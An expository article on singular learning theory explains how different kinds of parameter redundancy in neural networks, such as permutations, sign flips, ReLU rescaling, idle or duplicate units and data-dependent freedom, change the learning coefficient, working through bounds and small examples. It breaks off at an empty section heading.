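# Which kinds of parameter redundancy lower the learning coefficient

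## The learning coefficient and the ways parameters can be redundant

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and different parameter values can give the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves every output unchanged. So does doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out. ReLU is a common activation function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Singular learning theory is the branch of Bayesian statistics that studies such models. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2001. A low λ means the model is simpler than its parameter count suggests.

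Exchanging units does not change the learning coefficient λ, while the ReLU rescaling lowers it by exactly one half per unit in ordinary cases. Other kinds of redundancy lower it by amounts that depend on the activation function, the function the network has to learn, or the data.

### Volume near the best parameters

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of d real parameters. Suppose the data come from a true distribution q(x), and at least one setting reproduces q exactly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

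K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx

is zero where the model is right and positive everywhere else. For a network that predicts a number with bell-curve noise of unit variance, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between the network's output and the true function. The optimal set consists of all w with K(w) = 0.

The learning coefficient describes how much room there is around that set. Pick a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters, within some bounded region, for which K(w) is at most ε. As ε shrinks,

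V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number from 1 to d. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) compares two losses in two parameters. With K = w₁² + w₂², the volume of parameters with loss below ε shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ = 1. With K = w₁²w₂⁴, it shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 therefore reduces the first volume by a factor of 10,000 but the second by a factor of only 10. The paper also interprets λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error is halved.

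*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the logarithmic factor with K = a²b² on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. The optimal set is the two axes, and the region with K ≤ ε is a thin cross around them. Its area is 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. When two models differ in λ, λ determines which has the larger volume with K ≤ ε for small ε, so the multiplicity m matters only when their λ values are equal.

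### Why a Bayesian learner favours a low coefficient

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior density φ(w) over parameters and reweights it by how well each w predicts the n observed examples. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total weight:

F_n = −log ∫ p(X₁|w) ··· p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw

A low F_n means that the model, averaged over its prior, gave the data a high probability. Watanabe proved that

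F_n = nL_n + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

where L_n is the average negative log-likelihood at an optimal parameter and the last term stays bounded (in probability) as n grows.

The volume law makes this formula plausible. The likelihood at a parameter w is roughly e^(−nK(w)) times the likelihood at an optimal parameter. Parameters with K(w) well above 1/n therefore contribute almost nothing, and the integral depends mainly on the volume of parameters with K(w) below 1/n, which is V(1/n) ≈ c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a constant.

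The same expansion holds for a small neighbourhood of one optimal parameter, so the posterior favours neighbourhoods with lower λ when the fit is equally good. If two neighbourhoods both contain perfect fits but their coefficients differ by 1/2, the posterior odds between them grow as √n. With 10,000 examples, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of the lower coefficient, ignoring constants. A difference of 5 gives odds of 10²⁰ to 1. With enough data, a difference in fit still outweighs a difference in λ, because nL_n grows faster than λ log n. At 10,000 examples, a reduction of 1/2 in λ offsets a loss of only about 4.6 units of log-likelihood over the entire data set, which is little if the simpler solution predicts noticeably worse.

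A low λ also goes with better prediction on new data, because the expected error of the Bayesian average prediction is λ/n to leading order. These results concern the Bayesian posterior. As Levine says, it is an open question whether gradient descent, which people actually use to train networks, leads to the same choice.

### Regular models, and why networks are not regular

Classical statistics covers the regular case, which requires two things. Different parameters must give different distributions, so that the optimal set is a single point. And the Fisher information matrix, which records how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move, must be positive definite, so that K curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. The set K ≤ ε is then approximately an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε. In d dimensions its volume goes as ε^(d/2), so

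λ = d/2 and m = 1.

In a regular model, each parameter adds one half to the learning coefficient λ. This gives the (d/2) log n penalty of the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models. The steepness of the bowl hardly matters, because the curvature affects only the constant c, through the determinant of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local*. The regular value also doesn't depend on the data distribution. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) contrasts this with singular models, where λ can fall below d/2.

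Neural networks fail both requirements. They fail the first because exchanging hidden units changes the parameters but not the function. For the second, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei et al., 2020) shows that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights. The proof uses the rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, so the output has zero derivative along that direction. The Hessian at an optimal parameter therefore has determinant zero, and the ellipsoid formula does not apply.

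The second requirement can fail while the first holds. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 whose output is w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), a blend of two fixed functions. No two values of w give the same function. If f₁ is the truth, K rises quadratically as w moves away from 1, and λ = 1/2. If f₂ is the truth, K rises as the sixteenth power of w, and λ = 1/16. So λ can be low without any exact redundancy. Flat directions, along which K stays exactly zero, are therefore distinct from higher-order directions, along which K rises more slowly than a quadratic. The example also shows that λ depends on how a function is parametrised as well as on the function itself. Even if f₂ were a random lookup table and f₁ the identity, f₂ would have the lower λ in this model.

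Lau and colleagues prove, however, that any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse preserves both λ and m. Such a change can stretch volumes only by a bounded factor, which c absorbs. Hessian-based measures of flatness lack this property, and rescaling ReLU weights can change them.

### Global and local coefficients

The volume law also holds inside a small ball around a single optimal parameter, where the exponent is called the local learning coefficient (LLC). The global λ is the smallest LLC on the optimal set, because as ε shrinks, the neighbourhoods with the lowest exponent hold nearly all the volume.

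Two parameters that compute the same function can have different LLCs. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, gives the example of a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output that computes b·(ax)^k, with k ≥ 2. If the true function is zero, K is proportional to a^(2k)·b², and the optimal set is again the two axes.

At a point where b = 0 and a ≠ 0, only b affects K, quadratically, so the LLC is 1/2. At a point where a = 0 and b ≠ 0, K rises as a^(2k), so the LLC is 1/(2k). For k = 3 that is 1/6, which is also the global λ. A learner that ended up on the axis b = 0, away from the origin, would have the same outputs but three times the LLC. If the true function is any other function the network can compute, the optimal set is a smooth curve and λ is 1/2.

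In trained networks, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling parameters near the solution that training found. Exact values are rare because the one general method for finding them, resolution of singularities, is intractable for most models. Hitchcock and Hoogland use deep linear networks (products of weight matrices with no activation function between them) as their benchmark because the exact values for these networks are known from theory. For models with two parameters and a polynomial K, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact value in a number of steps at most quadratic in the degree of K. For networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds.

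### The Jacobian rank and the kinds of redundancy

The derivatives of the network's output with respect to its d parameters are d functions of the input. The Jacobian rank r is the number of these functions that are linearly independent, which is also the number of independent ways the outputs can change to first order. For b·ReLU(ax) with a and b positive, both derivatives are multiples of ReLU(x), so r = 1 although d = 2.

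The LLC is at least r/2, since K rises quadratically along r independent directions. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that it equals r/2 when the quadratic approximation to K is exact. The LLC can also exceed r/2, because the rank doesn't distinguish directions where K is flat from those where it rises more slowly than quadratically. In Graziani's network at a = 0, for example, both derivatives vanish, so r = 0, yet the LLC is 1/(2k).

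The table gives a minimal example of each kind of redundancy, where σ is any activation function and a and b are weights.

| Kind | Minimal example |
|---|---|
| Discrete symmetry | b₁σ(a₁x) + b₂σ(a₂x) is the same after swapping units 1 and 2 |
| Continuous symmetry | (b/t)·ReLU(tax) = b·ReLU(ax) for every t > 0 |
| Idle unit | 0·σ(ax) = 0, whatever a is |
| Duplicate unit | b₁σ(ax) + b₂σ(ax) depends only on b₁ + b₂ |
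| Crossing branches | K = a²b²: two lines of optimal parameters meet at the origin |
| Touching branches | K = b²(b − a²)²: a line and a parabola are tangent at the origin |
| Redundancy from the data | in a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, if x₂ is 0 in every example, a₂ is free |

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses "symmetry" in a strict sense, to mean a transformation of the whole parameter space that leaves the output unchanged for every input. The survey lists a symmetry for most standard components. Two consecutive linear layers have a large family of them, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves their product unchanged. The query and key matrices in a transformer's attention layers have a family of the same form. A tanh unit has only a sign flip, since −tanh(−z) = tanh(z).

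For tanh networks with one hidden layer and no superfluous units, *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves that sign flips and permutations are the only redundancy. A network with N hidden units therefore has 2^N·N! equivalent parameter settings (48 for three units), all isolated from one another.

Idle and duplicate units differ in that they free parameters only at special settings. For example, a can vary freely when b is zero, but not otherwise. Kohn and colleagues call these units inactive and redundant, respectively, and describe how to delete them without changing the function. An idle unit can be removed with no other change, but removing a duplicate requires suitably scaling its outgoing weight and adding it to that of the unit it copies.

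### Where a redundancy comes from and what it does

The origin of a redundancy is easily confused with its effect on the learning coefficient λ. The architecture may create the redundancy everywhere in parameter space, as with ReLU rescaling. The redundancy may instead exist only in a region, where it is called a regional symmetry here and a hidden symmetry in the ReLU literature. Or it may depend on the data and disappear when new inputs arrive. A redundancy may leave λ unchanged, lower it by one half for each lost dimension, or lower it by some other amount.

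Three models with two parameters each show how little the effect reveals about the origin:

- b·ReLU(ax), with ReLU(x) as the true function. For positive a, K is proportional to (ab − 1)², and the curve ab = 1 is optimal. The rescaling behind it holds at every setting of the weights.
- ReLU(a₁x) + ReLU(a₂x), with the same true function. While both weights are positive, K is proportional to (a₁ + a₂ − 1)². Once a₁ turns negative, its unit responds to negative inputs and the other unit cannot compensate, so the freedom is regional.
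- a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with x₂ always zero in the data. K depends on a₁ alone.

In all three cases λ is 1/2, whereas a regular two-parameter model has λ = 1, so measuring the coefficient doesn't distinguish them. Explaining why a network's LLC is low also requires looking at its weights and data.

The origin of a redundancy also doesn't determine its effect on λ. Permutations and ReLU rescalings both come from the architecture and hold everywhere, but a permutation only adds separate copies of the same neighbourhood, which multiplies V(ε) by a whole number and so changes c but not λ. In Graziani's network, the effect varies within a single architecture. The network always has the rescaling that multiplies a by t and divides b by t^k. When the true function is nonzero, this rescaling makes one dimension redundant and λ is 1/2. When the true function is zero, λ is 1/(2k), because the unit can now be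 idle, and K is very flat when it is idle because a = 0.

### Analytic models and ReLU networks

The theorems above assume that K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Networks with tanh or polynomial activations satisfy this under mild conditions. ReLU has a kink at zero, which can make K non-analytic. In the second of the three models, with inputs spread evenly around zero, K is proportional to (a₁ + a₂ − 1)² when both weights are positive and to a₁² + (a₂ − 1)² when a₁ is negative. Each formula is a polynomial, so one can find the volume in each region and add the results. In larger ReLU networks with continuous inputs, the parameter space may not divide into such regions, and Murfet and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, λ is undefined for these networks.

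They argue that ReLU's kink is probably harmless, based on an experiment with networks of five hidden units and 21 parameters. The estimates for ReLU and for SiLU, a similar but smooth activation, were 0.526 and 0.522 for the simplest true function, and 0.555 and 0.556 for the most complicated. This is mild evidence, because they set the SiLU so steep that it was nearly a ReLU.

The absolute values of the estimates are harder to accept. In the most complicated case, all five units are in use, the five rescalings account for all the flat directions, and the rank r is 16, so λ is at least 8. The estimate is 0.56. Murfet and colleagues take this gap as a sign that K is not quadratic near the optimal set, but given the rank, it is more likely that the estimate failed.

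Later results are mixed. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends exact analysis from deep linear networks to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so the kink does not rule out all theory. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves a theorem about the LLC for analytic losses and tests it on small ReLU networks, but the experiments do not clearly support it. A value of λ for a ReLU network is most reliable when the polynomial pieces of K can be written out, as in the small examples here.

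## What each parameter direction adds to the coefficient

In a regular model, each of the d parameters adds one half to the learning coefficient λ. Near an optimal parameter of a singular model, r directions still add one half each, where r is the Jacobian rank. The other d − r directions add less, and some add nothing. If K is analytic, a change of coordinates separates the two groups, and the local λ is the sum of their contributions.

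### Separating the quadratic directions

Place the optimal parameter at the origin. Then there are r coordinates u and d − r coordinates v in which

K = u₁² + … + u_r² + R(v)

where the remainder R is never negative and its power series begins at order four or higher.

The proof in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* amounts to completing the square. At an optimal parameter, the Hessian of K equals the Fisher information matrix, which has rank r. A linear change of coordinates therefore separates r directions u, in which K curves upwards, from the remaining directions v, in which it has zero curvature. For each small fixed v, K has a single minimum over nearby u, at u = s(v). If u is measured from that minimum, K is a constant plus a quadratic expression in u. The expression's coefficient matrix varies smoothly and stays positive definite, so a further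 rescaling of u turns the expression into a sum of squares. The remaining term is R(v) = K(s(v), v), the minimum value of K for that v.

The floor R has no constant, linear or quadratic term at the origin. Its first term can't be cubic either, because R would then be negative on one side of the origin, and K is never negative. So R has no terms below order four.

Smooth changes of coordinates preserve λ, and u and v no longer interact, so

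λ = r/2 + λ(R)

with λ(R) = 0 when R vanishes identically. The multiplicity m is that of R, or 1 if R vanishes. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove this rule for use on LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a large network by adding a product of two small matrices to one of its weight matrices. They start from the errors whose squares make up K. After a change of coordinates, r of the errors are themselves coordinates and the others begin at second order, so the squares of the others begin at fourth order.

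The change of coordinates matters because a flat direction can be curved, and testing K along straight lines will then miss it. For example, K = (x − y²)² and K = x² + y⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, and both equal y⁴ along the y-axis. But the first is zero along the parabola x = y², so R = 0 and λ = 1/2. In the second, R = y⁴ and λ = 3/4.

Checking each parameter axis separately can also overestimate the learning coefficient λ. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives the example K = (x + y)² + y⁴. K rises quadratically along both axes, which suggests λ = 1. Substituting u = x + y and v = y turns K into u² + v⁴, so λ is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

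### One variable at a time

Suppose K = w^(2k) for a single parameter w. The condition K ≤ ε confines w to an interval of length 2ε^(1/(2k)), so λ = 1/(2k). A quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, a fourth-power direction adds 1/4, and a sixth-power direction adds 1/6. A flat direction adds 0 because its interval does not shrink as ε decreases. For ε = 10⁻⁸, the interval has length 0.0002 in the quadratic case and 0.02 in the fourth-power case.

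### Independent and coupled variables

These contributions add up when K is a sum of terms in separate variables. Let K = K₁(x) + K₂(y), where neither term is negative. If K ≤ ε, both terms are at most ε. Conversely, if both terms are at most ε/2, then K ≤ ε. The volume therefore lies between two products:

V₁(ε/2)·V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε)·V₂(ε)

Both products shrink as ε^(λ₁+λ₂), up to logarithmic factors, so λ = λ₁ + λ₂. Comparing the powers of the logarithms gives m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. Lin proves the same rule by factoring the integral of e^(−n(K₁+K₂)) into two integrals.

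The argument fails when variables multiply each other. In K = (xy)², whose optimal set is the cross described earlier, x is flat if y = 0 and quadratic otherwise, so it has no fixed contribution of its own. On the same square as before, a given x with |x| > √ε allows y to range up to √ε/|x|, so the area with K ≤ ε is

4√ε + 4∫ (√ε/x) dx, with x running from √ε to 1.

Every tenfold range of x contributes the same amount to the integral, which produces a logarithmic factor and makes m = 2. The coefficient λ is 1/2, whereas two independent quadratic directions would give 1.

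Lin also gives a rule for products of functions of separate variables. If K₁(x) and K₂(y) have coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, the λ of K₁(x)·K₂(y) is the smaller of the two, and if they are equal, their multiplicities add. For w₁²w₂⁴, the two coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, which gives the earlier value of 1/4.

Products of this kind also appear in ordinary statistical models. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) studies a model of test answers in which a person of ability t answers question j correctly with log-odds a_j(t − b_j). Here b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j measures how sharply it separates strong from weak respondents. If there is one person, with ability fixed at zero and an even chance on every question, then K is within constant factors of Σ a_j²b_j² near the point where every a_j and b_j is zero. With ten questions,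 the model has 20 parameters. The Jacobian rank at that point is 0, so the quadratic approximation to K vanishes, but λ = 5 and m = 11. Each product adds 1/2 to λ and 1 to m.

With five people instead of one, the model has four more parameters, but λ at the all-zero point is still 5. Setting the ten a_j to zero gives every answer probability 1/2, regardless of the abilities and difficulties. The multiplicity falls to 1 because the products now share the abilities and are no longer independent. These values apply in the limit where the same people take the same test repeatedly. The formulas do not cover the case test designers usually consider, in which the number of people grows.

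When a polynomial remainder couples two variables in a more complicated way, the algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* still gives λ(R). With more than two variables, the rank at least limits the possible values of λ.

### Bounds from the Jacobian rank

Knowing only d and r, one can say that

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

Because λ(R) is never negative, the formula λ = r/2 + λ(R) gives the lower bound λ ≥ r/2. Equality holds exactly when R is zero everywhere near the point. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity* proves this bound at every local minimum of an analytic expected loss, including minima where the model does not reproduce the true distribution.

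The upper bound is due to Lin. Since R begins at order four or higher, it is at most C·(v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + …) near the origin for some constant C. Each fourth power adds 1/4, so R adds at most (d − r)/4, and the upper bound is r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4. Lin's proof instead uses the exponents of the terms in the power series. His threshold for a set of equations is twice λ, so he states the bound as (d + r)/2.

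Each direction missing from the rank lowers λ by between 1/4 and 1/2 on average, relative to the regular value d/2. With 1,000 parameters and a rank of 600, λ lies between 300 and 400, compared with the regular value of 500. If some directions are known to be flat, one can leave them out of d to get a tighter upper bound, as Graziani does for the symmetries of polynomial networks.

The rank does not determine which of two parameter settings has the lower λ. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity* compares settings of a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, which has 26 weights. The true function needs only one hidden unit. The three settings below all compute it but differ in the second unit's weights.

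| Weights of the second hidden unit | r | r/2 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming zero, outgoing nonzero | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Incoming nonzero, outgoing zero | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Both zero | 12 | 6 | 7 |

The last setting has the lowest rank but the same LLC as the first. In suitable coordinates, its remainder is comparable to |p|²·|q|², where p consists of two incoming weights and q of nine outgoing ones. The factor |p|² alone has λ = 1 and |q|² alone has λ = 9/2. By the product rule, their product has the smaller of the two values, λ = 1, which accounts for the difference between 6 and 7. A Hessian calculation would miss this contribution because the remainder has no quadratic part.

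### A smooth optimal set with a low coefficient

In (xy)², the low coefficient goes with an optimal set that crosses itself. A smooth optimal set can have a lower coefficient than the flat directions along it account for. The codimension of the set is d minus its dimension, and λ would be half the codimension if K rose quadratically in every direction leading away from the set. Watanabe had shown that λ is never more than half the codimension, and Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives an example where it is less.

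The model describes the number of heads when someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice. The first coin is picked with probability 1/2 − τ and lands heads with probability 1/2 + θ₁. The second is picked with probability 1/2 + τ and lands heads with probability 1/2 + θ₂. The true distribution is that of a fair coin tossed twice. The model reproduces it when θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, and τ can then take any value because both coins are fair. Near the origin, the optimal set is therefore a straight line in three-dimensional space. Its codimension is 2, and half of that is 1.

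Two tosses carry information about only two features of the coins. One is the average shift A = (1/2 − τ)θ₁ + (1/2 + τ)θ₂. The other is the average squared shift B, given by the same formula with θ₁² and θ₂². The probabilities of zero, one and two heads are 1/4 − A + B, 1/2 − 2B and 1/4 + A + B, and to leading order

K = 4A² + 8B².

If both coins shift the same way, A changes and K rises quadratically. If they shift in opposite directions so that A stays at zero, only B changes, and because B is quadratic in the shifts, K rises as their fourth power. For τ = 0, moving both coins to a heads probability of 0.6 gives K ≈ 0.041, while moving one to 0.6 and the other to 0.4 gives K ≈ 0.0008, about fifty times less.

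Kurumadani treats τ as a constant and replaces θ₁ by x = θ₁ + θ₂(1 + 2τ)/(1 − 2τ), which is proportional to A. This gives

K = (1 − 2τ)²·x² + [8(1 + 2τ)²/(1 − 2τ)²]·θ₂⁴ + higher-order terms.

The factors containing τ stay positive near τ = 0 and the higher-order terms are too small to matter, so neither affects λ. The x direction adds 1/2 to λ, θ₂ adds 1/4 and τ adds nothing. Hence λ = 3/4 and m = 1, although the optimal set is smooth near the origin. The rank is 1, so the general bounds place λ between 1/2 and 1. Leaving out the flat direction τ lowers the upper bound to (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4, which is the exact value of λ.

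Kurumadani's general formula covers smooth points of this kind. Let c be the codimension of the optimal set. Suppose that the model's log-probabilities change at first order in r directions and only at order k in the other c − r, and that no combination of first-order changes can cancel the order-k ones. Then

λ = r/2 + (c − r)/(2k).

For the coins, c = 2, r = 1 and k = 2. At any smooth point of an optimal set, λ equals half the codimension exactly when the Jacobian rank equals the codimension. If the rank is lower, applying Lin's bound without the flat directions shows that λ is strictly less than half the codimension.

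The same calculation applies to a mixture of H coins when the truth is still a single fair coin. At a point where every coin has positive weight, all H heads probabilities must equal 1/2, while the H − 1 free weights are flat. The rank is again 1, so the LLC is 1/2 + (H − 1)/4. Each extra coin adds two parameters, a weight and a heads probability, but raises the LLC by only 1/4. With ten coins the model has 19 parameters and an LLC of 2.75 at this point, whereas a regular model of that size would have λ = 9.5. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) notes that the LLC at any single optimal parameter is an upper bound on the global λ, so the global λ may be lower than 2.75.

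## Discrete symmetries: permutations and sign flips

In a tanh network with one hidden layer of h units, swaps and sign flips combine into 2^h·h! transformations. A sign flip negates a unit's bias and every weight into and out of it. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) gives the number for ten units as 3.7 billion. With several hidden layers, the total is the product of the numbers for each layer. These symmetries do not change the learning coefficient λ or its multiplicity m.

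### Counting the copies

Let G be a finite group of symmetries with |G| elements. Swaps and sign flips only reorder coordinates and change their signs, so they preserve volume. Take an optimal parameter whose |G| images are all different, and a ball B around it small enough that the images of B don't overlap. Since K has the same value at w and at every image of w, each image of B contains the same volume of parameters with K ≤ ε. Together they contain

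|G|·V_B(ε) ≈ |G|·c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

Only the constant has changed.

The same argument holds when the images overlap. Reed and Marks describe how the symmetries divide weight space into identical cones, each of which contains every function the network can compute. For tanh units, one such cone is the set of parameters whose hidden biases satisfy c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ c_h ≥ 0, because sign flips can make every bias non-negative and swaps can then sort them. In any region that the symmetries map to itself, the volume with K ≤ ε is exactly |G| times the volume in one cone. Restricting a learner to one cone would therefore leave λ and m unchanged.

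When a network has more units than it needs, the permuted copies of an optimal parameter are no longer isolated. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, show that if the optimal parameters of a minimal-width network are isolated permutations of one another, adding one unit to each hidden layer joins them all into a single connected set. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studies tanh networks with one hidden layer and proves that if the function needs at most half of the available units, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent parameters.

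Extra solutions that no symmetry relates to each other don't lower the global λ either, if they all have the same LLC. Graziani discusses a function that a polynomial network can compute in three separate ways, not counting permutations and rescalings. The Jacobian has rank 8 at all the optimal parameters, so λ = 4 and m = 1, as for a typical function of that network.

*Learning Capacity* (2023) describes λ roughly as the codimension of the model after accounting for symmetries, and gives permutations as its example. The example is misleading because permutations don't remove any dimensions. In *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026), the symmetry group of a network combines rescalings with permutations, and only the rescalings contribute to the group's dimension.

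### How large the constant is

If the prior gives equal density to all the copies, the total weight in the free energy integral is |G| times the weight near one copy. The free energy is therefore lower by log|G|:

F_n = F_n(one copy) − log|G|.

Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, show that the copies of an optimal parameter all lie on one sphere centred at zero. A Gaussian prior with the same centre and equal variance in every direction therefore gives them equal density. A prior that gives some copies higher density than others changes the size of the correction, but the correction still doesn't depend on n as long as the prior's density is positive and continuous.

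The correction can be large. For one layer of 100 tanh units,

log(100!·2^100) ≈ 363.7 + 69.3 = 433 nats,

where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so 433 nats are worth as much as 31 units of λ. Suppose the network has one input and one output, and hence 301 parameters. At an optimal parameter with no superfluous units, the derivatives of the output are linearly independent, so λ = 150.5 and λ log n is about 2,080 nats. The symmetry correction offsets a fifth of that. With 10¹² examples it is still 433 nats, but now worth only about 16 units of λ.

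Permutation and sign-flip symmetries don't help a Bayesian learner choose between two functions that each have 100!·2^100 copies in parameter space. The copies lower both free energies by 433 nats, so the difference between them stays the same.

The correction matters when comparing networks of different widths. Going from 100 to 101 tanh units multiplies the number of copies by 202, a difference of 5.3 nats. The same problem arises in mixture models, where exchanging the k components gives k! copies. A sampler that visits only one labelling can give the wrong total. Steele, Raftery and Emond report that Neal found an error of this kind in Chib's published results for a mixture model.

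### Why local estimates miss the copies

Let θᵢ be the list of all weights into and out of unit i, including its bias. Swapping units i and j moves the network's parameter by √2·|θᵢ − θⱼ|, and flipping the sign of every entry of θᵢ moves it by 2|θᵢ|. Unless two units are nearly identical or one is nearly zero, a sampler that stays close to the trained solution never reaches a swapped or sign-flipped copy of that solution.

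If the sampler reached a permuted or sign-flipped copy of the starting parameters, the LLC estimate would barely change. LLC estimators use the average loss of the sampled parameters, and the losses have the same distribution around every copy.

An experiment in *Data-driven effective model shows a liquid-like deep learning* (2020) is consistent with this. The paper fits a statistical model to a collection of weight settings found by training, then uses the model to estimate how many solutions lie at each distance from a given one. Adding permuted copies to the collection increased the overall estimate in four network set-ups but did not change the estimate close to any given solution.

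### Where copies merge

The exception concerns parameters that a symmetry leaves in place. Let R be a symmetry that reverses some directions in parameter space and leaves the others alone. Let w₀ be a parameter that R does not move, and n a direction that R reverses. For every input x and every number s, the network's output f satisfies

f(w₀ + sn, x) = f(R(w₀ + sn), x) = f(w₀ − sn, x).

The output is thus an even function of s, and its derivative at s = 0 is zero.

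So if R reverses q directions, the Jacobian rank r at w₀ is at most d − q. If w₀ is also optimal, Lin's bound (d + r)/4 gives λ ≤ d/2 − q/4. Swapping two units reverses the differences between their weights and fixes any parameter at which the units are identical. With one input and one output, each unit has three parameters, so q = 3 and λ is at least 3/4 below the regular value d/2.

In the earlier two-coin model, separate copies turn into a degenerate point. Fix τ = 0, so that both coins are equally likely and exchanging them is a symmetry. Let t be the average of the shifts θ₁ and θ₂, and s half their difference. Exchanging the coins changes the sign of s, and the probabilities of the outcomes depend only on t and t² + s².

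Suppose the true coins land heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Then K is comparable to t² + (t² + s² − 0.01)², which is zero at t = 0 and s = ±0.1. Near each of these two copies, K is quadratic in both variables, so λ = 1. If both true coins are fair, the copies merge at s = 0 and λ = 3/4, as found earlier.

Merging also matters when the copies are close but distinct. For the coins with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, K is only about 0.0008 halfway between the copies. With far fewer than 1/0.0008 = 1,250 observations, the posterior covers both copies as a single region, and λ = 1 does not yet describe it.

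*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) gives a version of the argument for any linear symmetry S, including one that cycles three units. Differentiating f(Sw, x) = f(w, x) at a parameter with Sw = w gives J = JS, where J is the Jacobian. Hence J(I − S) = 0, so J vanishes on every direction of the form v − Sv.

The paper's example has two identical units without biases, both with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b. Changing the outgoing weights to b + s and b − s leaves the output exactly unchanged, as the paper says. Changing the incoming weights to a + s and a − s changes the output by about b·s²x²σ″(ax), so that direction is flat only to first order, although according to the paper it also leaves the output unchanged.

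Symmetry accounts for only some of the degenerate points in a network. A point where two units have the same incoming weights but different outgoing weights is also degenerate, even though swapping the units changes the parameters. In general, λ at points with duplicate units needs a separate calculation.

### Whether training reaches these points

The parameters that a symmetry leaves fixed have zero volume, so a random starting point almost never lies on them. They matter in practice only if training moves towards them. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) studies this for mirror symmetries, its name for the reversals R above. By the same evenness argument, at any parameter that R leaves fixed, the gradient of the loss has no component along the directions R reverses, whatever the data. Gradient descent that starts with two identical units therefore keeps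 them identical. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) derives such sets, which training cannot leave once it is on them, for permutations and sign flips in deep networks.

Ziyin identifies two forces that push training towards the fixed points. The first is weight decay, a penalty γ|w|² that keeps weights small. Moving a parameter to the nearest fixed point, at a distance s, reduces |w|² by s², so the fixed point has the lower total loss whenever the fit worsens by less than γs². Ziyin also proves that all minima lie at fixed points once γ is large enough, but the proof uses a γ so large that the total loss has only one minimum, so we can infer little from it about ordinary training.

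The second force is the noise from training on small batches of data. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the distance s by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the current batch's loss in that direction. The distance shrinks to zero if the average of log|1 − ηh| over batches is negative. For example, if ηh is 0.8 for half the batches and −1 for the other half, its average is −0.1, so training on all the data at once would increase s by 10% per step. But the individual batches multiply s by 0.2 or by 2, so one batch of each kind shrinks s to 0.4 of its size.

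To test this, Ziyin trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 image set. Units in the second-to-last layer formed blocks with strongly correlated activations when the network was trained with weight decay, but rarely did so without it. Correlated units are not necessarily identical, so this is evidence that the network moved towards the fixed points, not that it reached them. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) proposes that training consists mainly of jumps between parameters with more and less symmetry, but this is still a hypothesis.

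### Removing the symmetries

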